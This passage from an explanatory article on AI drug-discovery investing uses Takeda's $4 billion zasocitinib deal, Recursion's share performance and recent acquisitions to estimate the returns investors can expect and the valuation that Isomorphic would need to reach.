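Takeda bought Nimbus's psoriasis drug, zasocitinib, in February 2023 for $4 billion upfront. It also agreed to pay $1 billion if yearly sales reach $4 billion and another $1 billion if they reach $5 billion. The upfront payment was two thirds of the deal's maximum value, compared with 2.3% for the early research contracts described above. Nimbus could ask for so much because the drug had already worked in Phase 2, and Bristol Myers Squibb had just won approval for a psoriasis pill that acts on the same target.

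The valuation formula gives an idea of what Takeda expected when it paid $4 billion for zasocitinib in 2023. At Chancellor's rates, a drug that has passed Phase 2 has about a 50% chance of approval. If approval was four years away and the discount rate was 10%, zasocitinib had to be worth about $12 billion at approval to justify the price, before trial costs. That is six times the value of the example drug used earlier, so the sale is a poor guide to what an average AI-designed drug would sell for, even leaving aside how much of zasocitinib's design came from physics simulation.

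Nimbus's investors received their money without paying for Phase 3 or waiting for its results. Schrödinger, which owned a small part of Nimbus and had provided software used to design the drug, received about $147 million from the sale. Nimbus had similarly sold its liver disease programme to Gilead in 2016 for $400 million upfront. The lead drug later disappointed in a Phase 2 trial, but Nimbus had already been able to pay its investors.

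Other startups would gain in the same way from selling a drug after Phase 2, but only if they still owned it. Many AI companies license their molecules before the first trial because they need the upfront payment to cover their costs.

### Returns so far

PitchBook estimates that venture investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug discovery this decade, ten times what Takeda paid upfront for zasocitinib. Most of that money is still in private companies whose value can only be estimated, so nobody can calculate the field's overall return. Venture funds also seldom publish their results for individual companies.

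Early investors can profit even if a company's share price later falls. A six-month lock-up on Recursion's shares would have ended in October 2021, when they still traded at or above the $18 offer price. Early backers who had paid much less could have sold at a good profit then. Public shareholders who bought at $18 and held until October 2026 lost about 24% a year. Eikon's private investors, by contrast, took a large loss before the public could buy shares.

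Investors can also exit through a sale to a general AI company, as with Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio. Anthropic reportedly paid in its own stock, which has traded publicly since November 2026. A general AI company may pay for a team and its technology without waiting for a drug to pass Phase 2. So far there have been only a few such purchases, and most were too small to repay the investors in a megaround.

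Today's companies have some advantages over those of 2021. Generate and Insilico have drugs in Phase 3, whereas Recursion and Exscientia listed when their programmes were at much earlier stages. Insilico has also made a half-year profit, though that profit depends on new upfront payments. The design models are better, and large drug companies urgently need replacements for products that are losing their patents. The law firm Gibson Dunn estimates that more than $200 billion of revenue is at risk between 2025 and 2030, so a startup with a good drug should find many buyers.

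That argument is strongest for companies with results in patients. The buyers in J.P. Morgan's count still preferred drugs that were approved or in mid- to late-stage trials, and BioPharma Dive found in the spring that every company that had gone public since 2024 had a drug in trials. Isomorphic has better technology than the 2021 companies had, but it raised $5 billion before testing a drug in people. If its new investors bought 20% of the company and want a 10% annual return over seven years, Isomorphic must be worth about $49 billion at the end of that period, or 12 times what Takeda paid upfront for zasocitinib.
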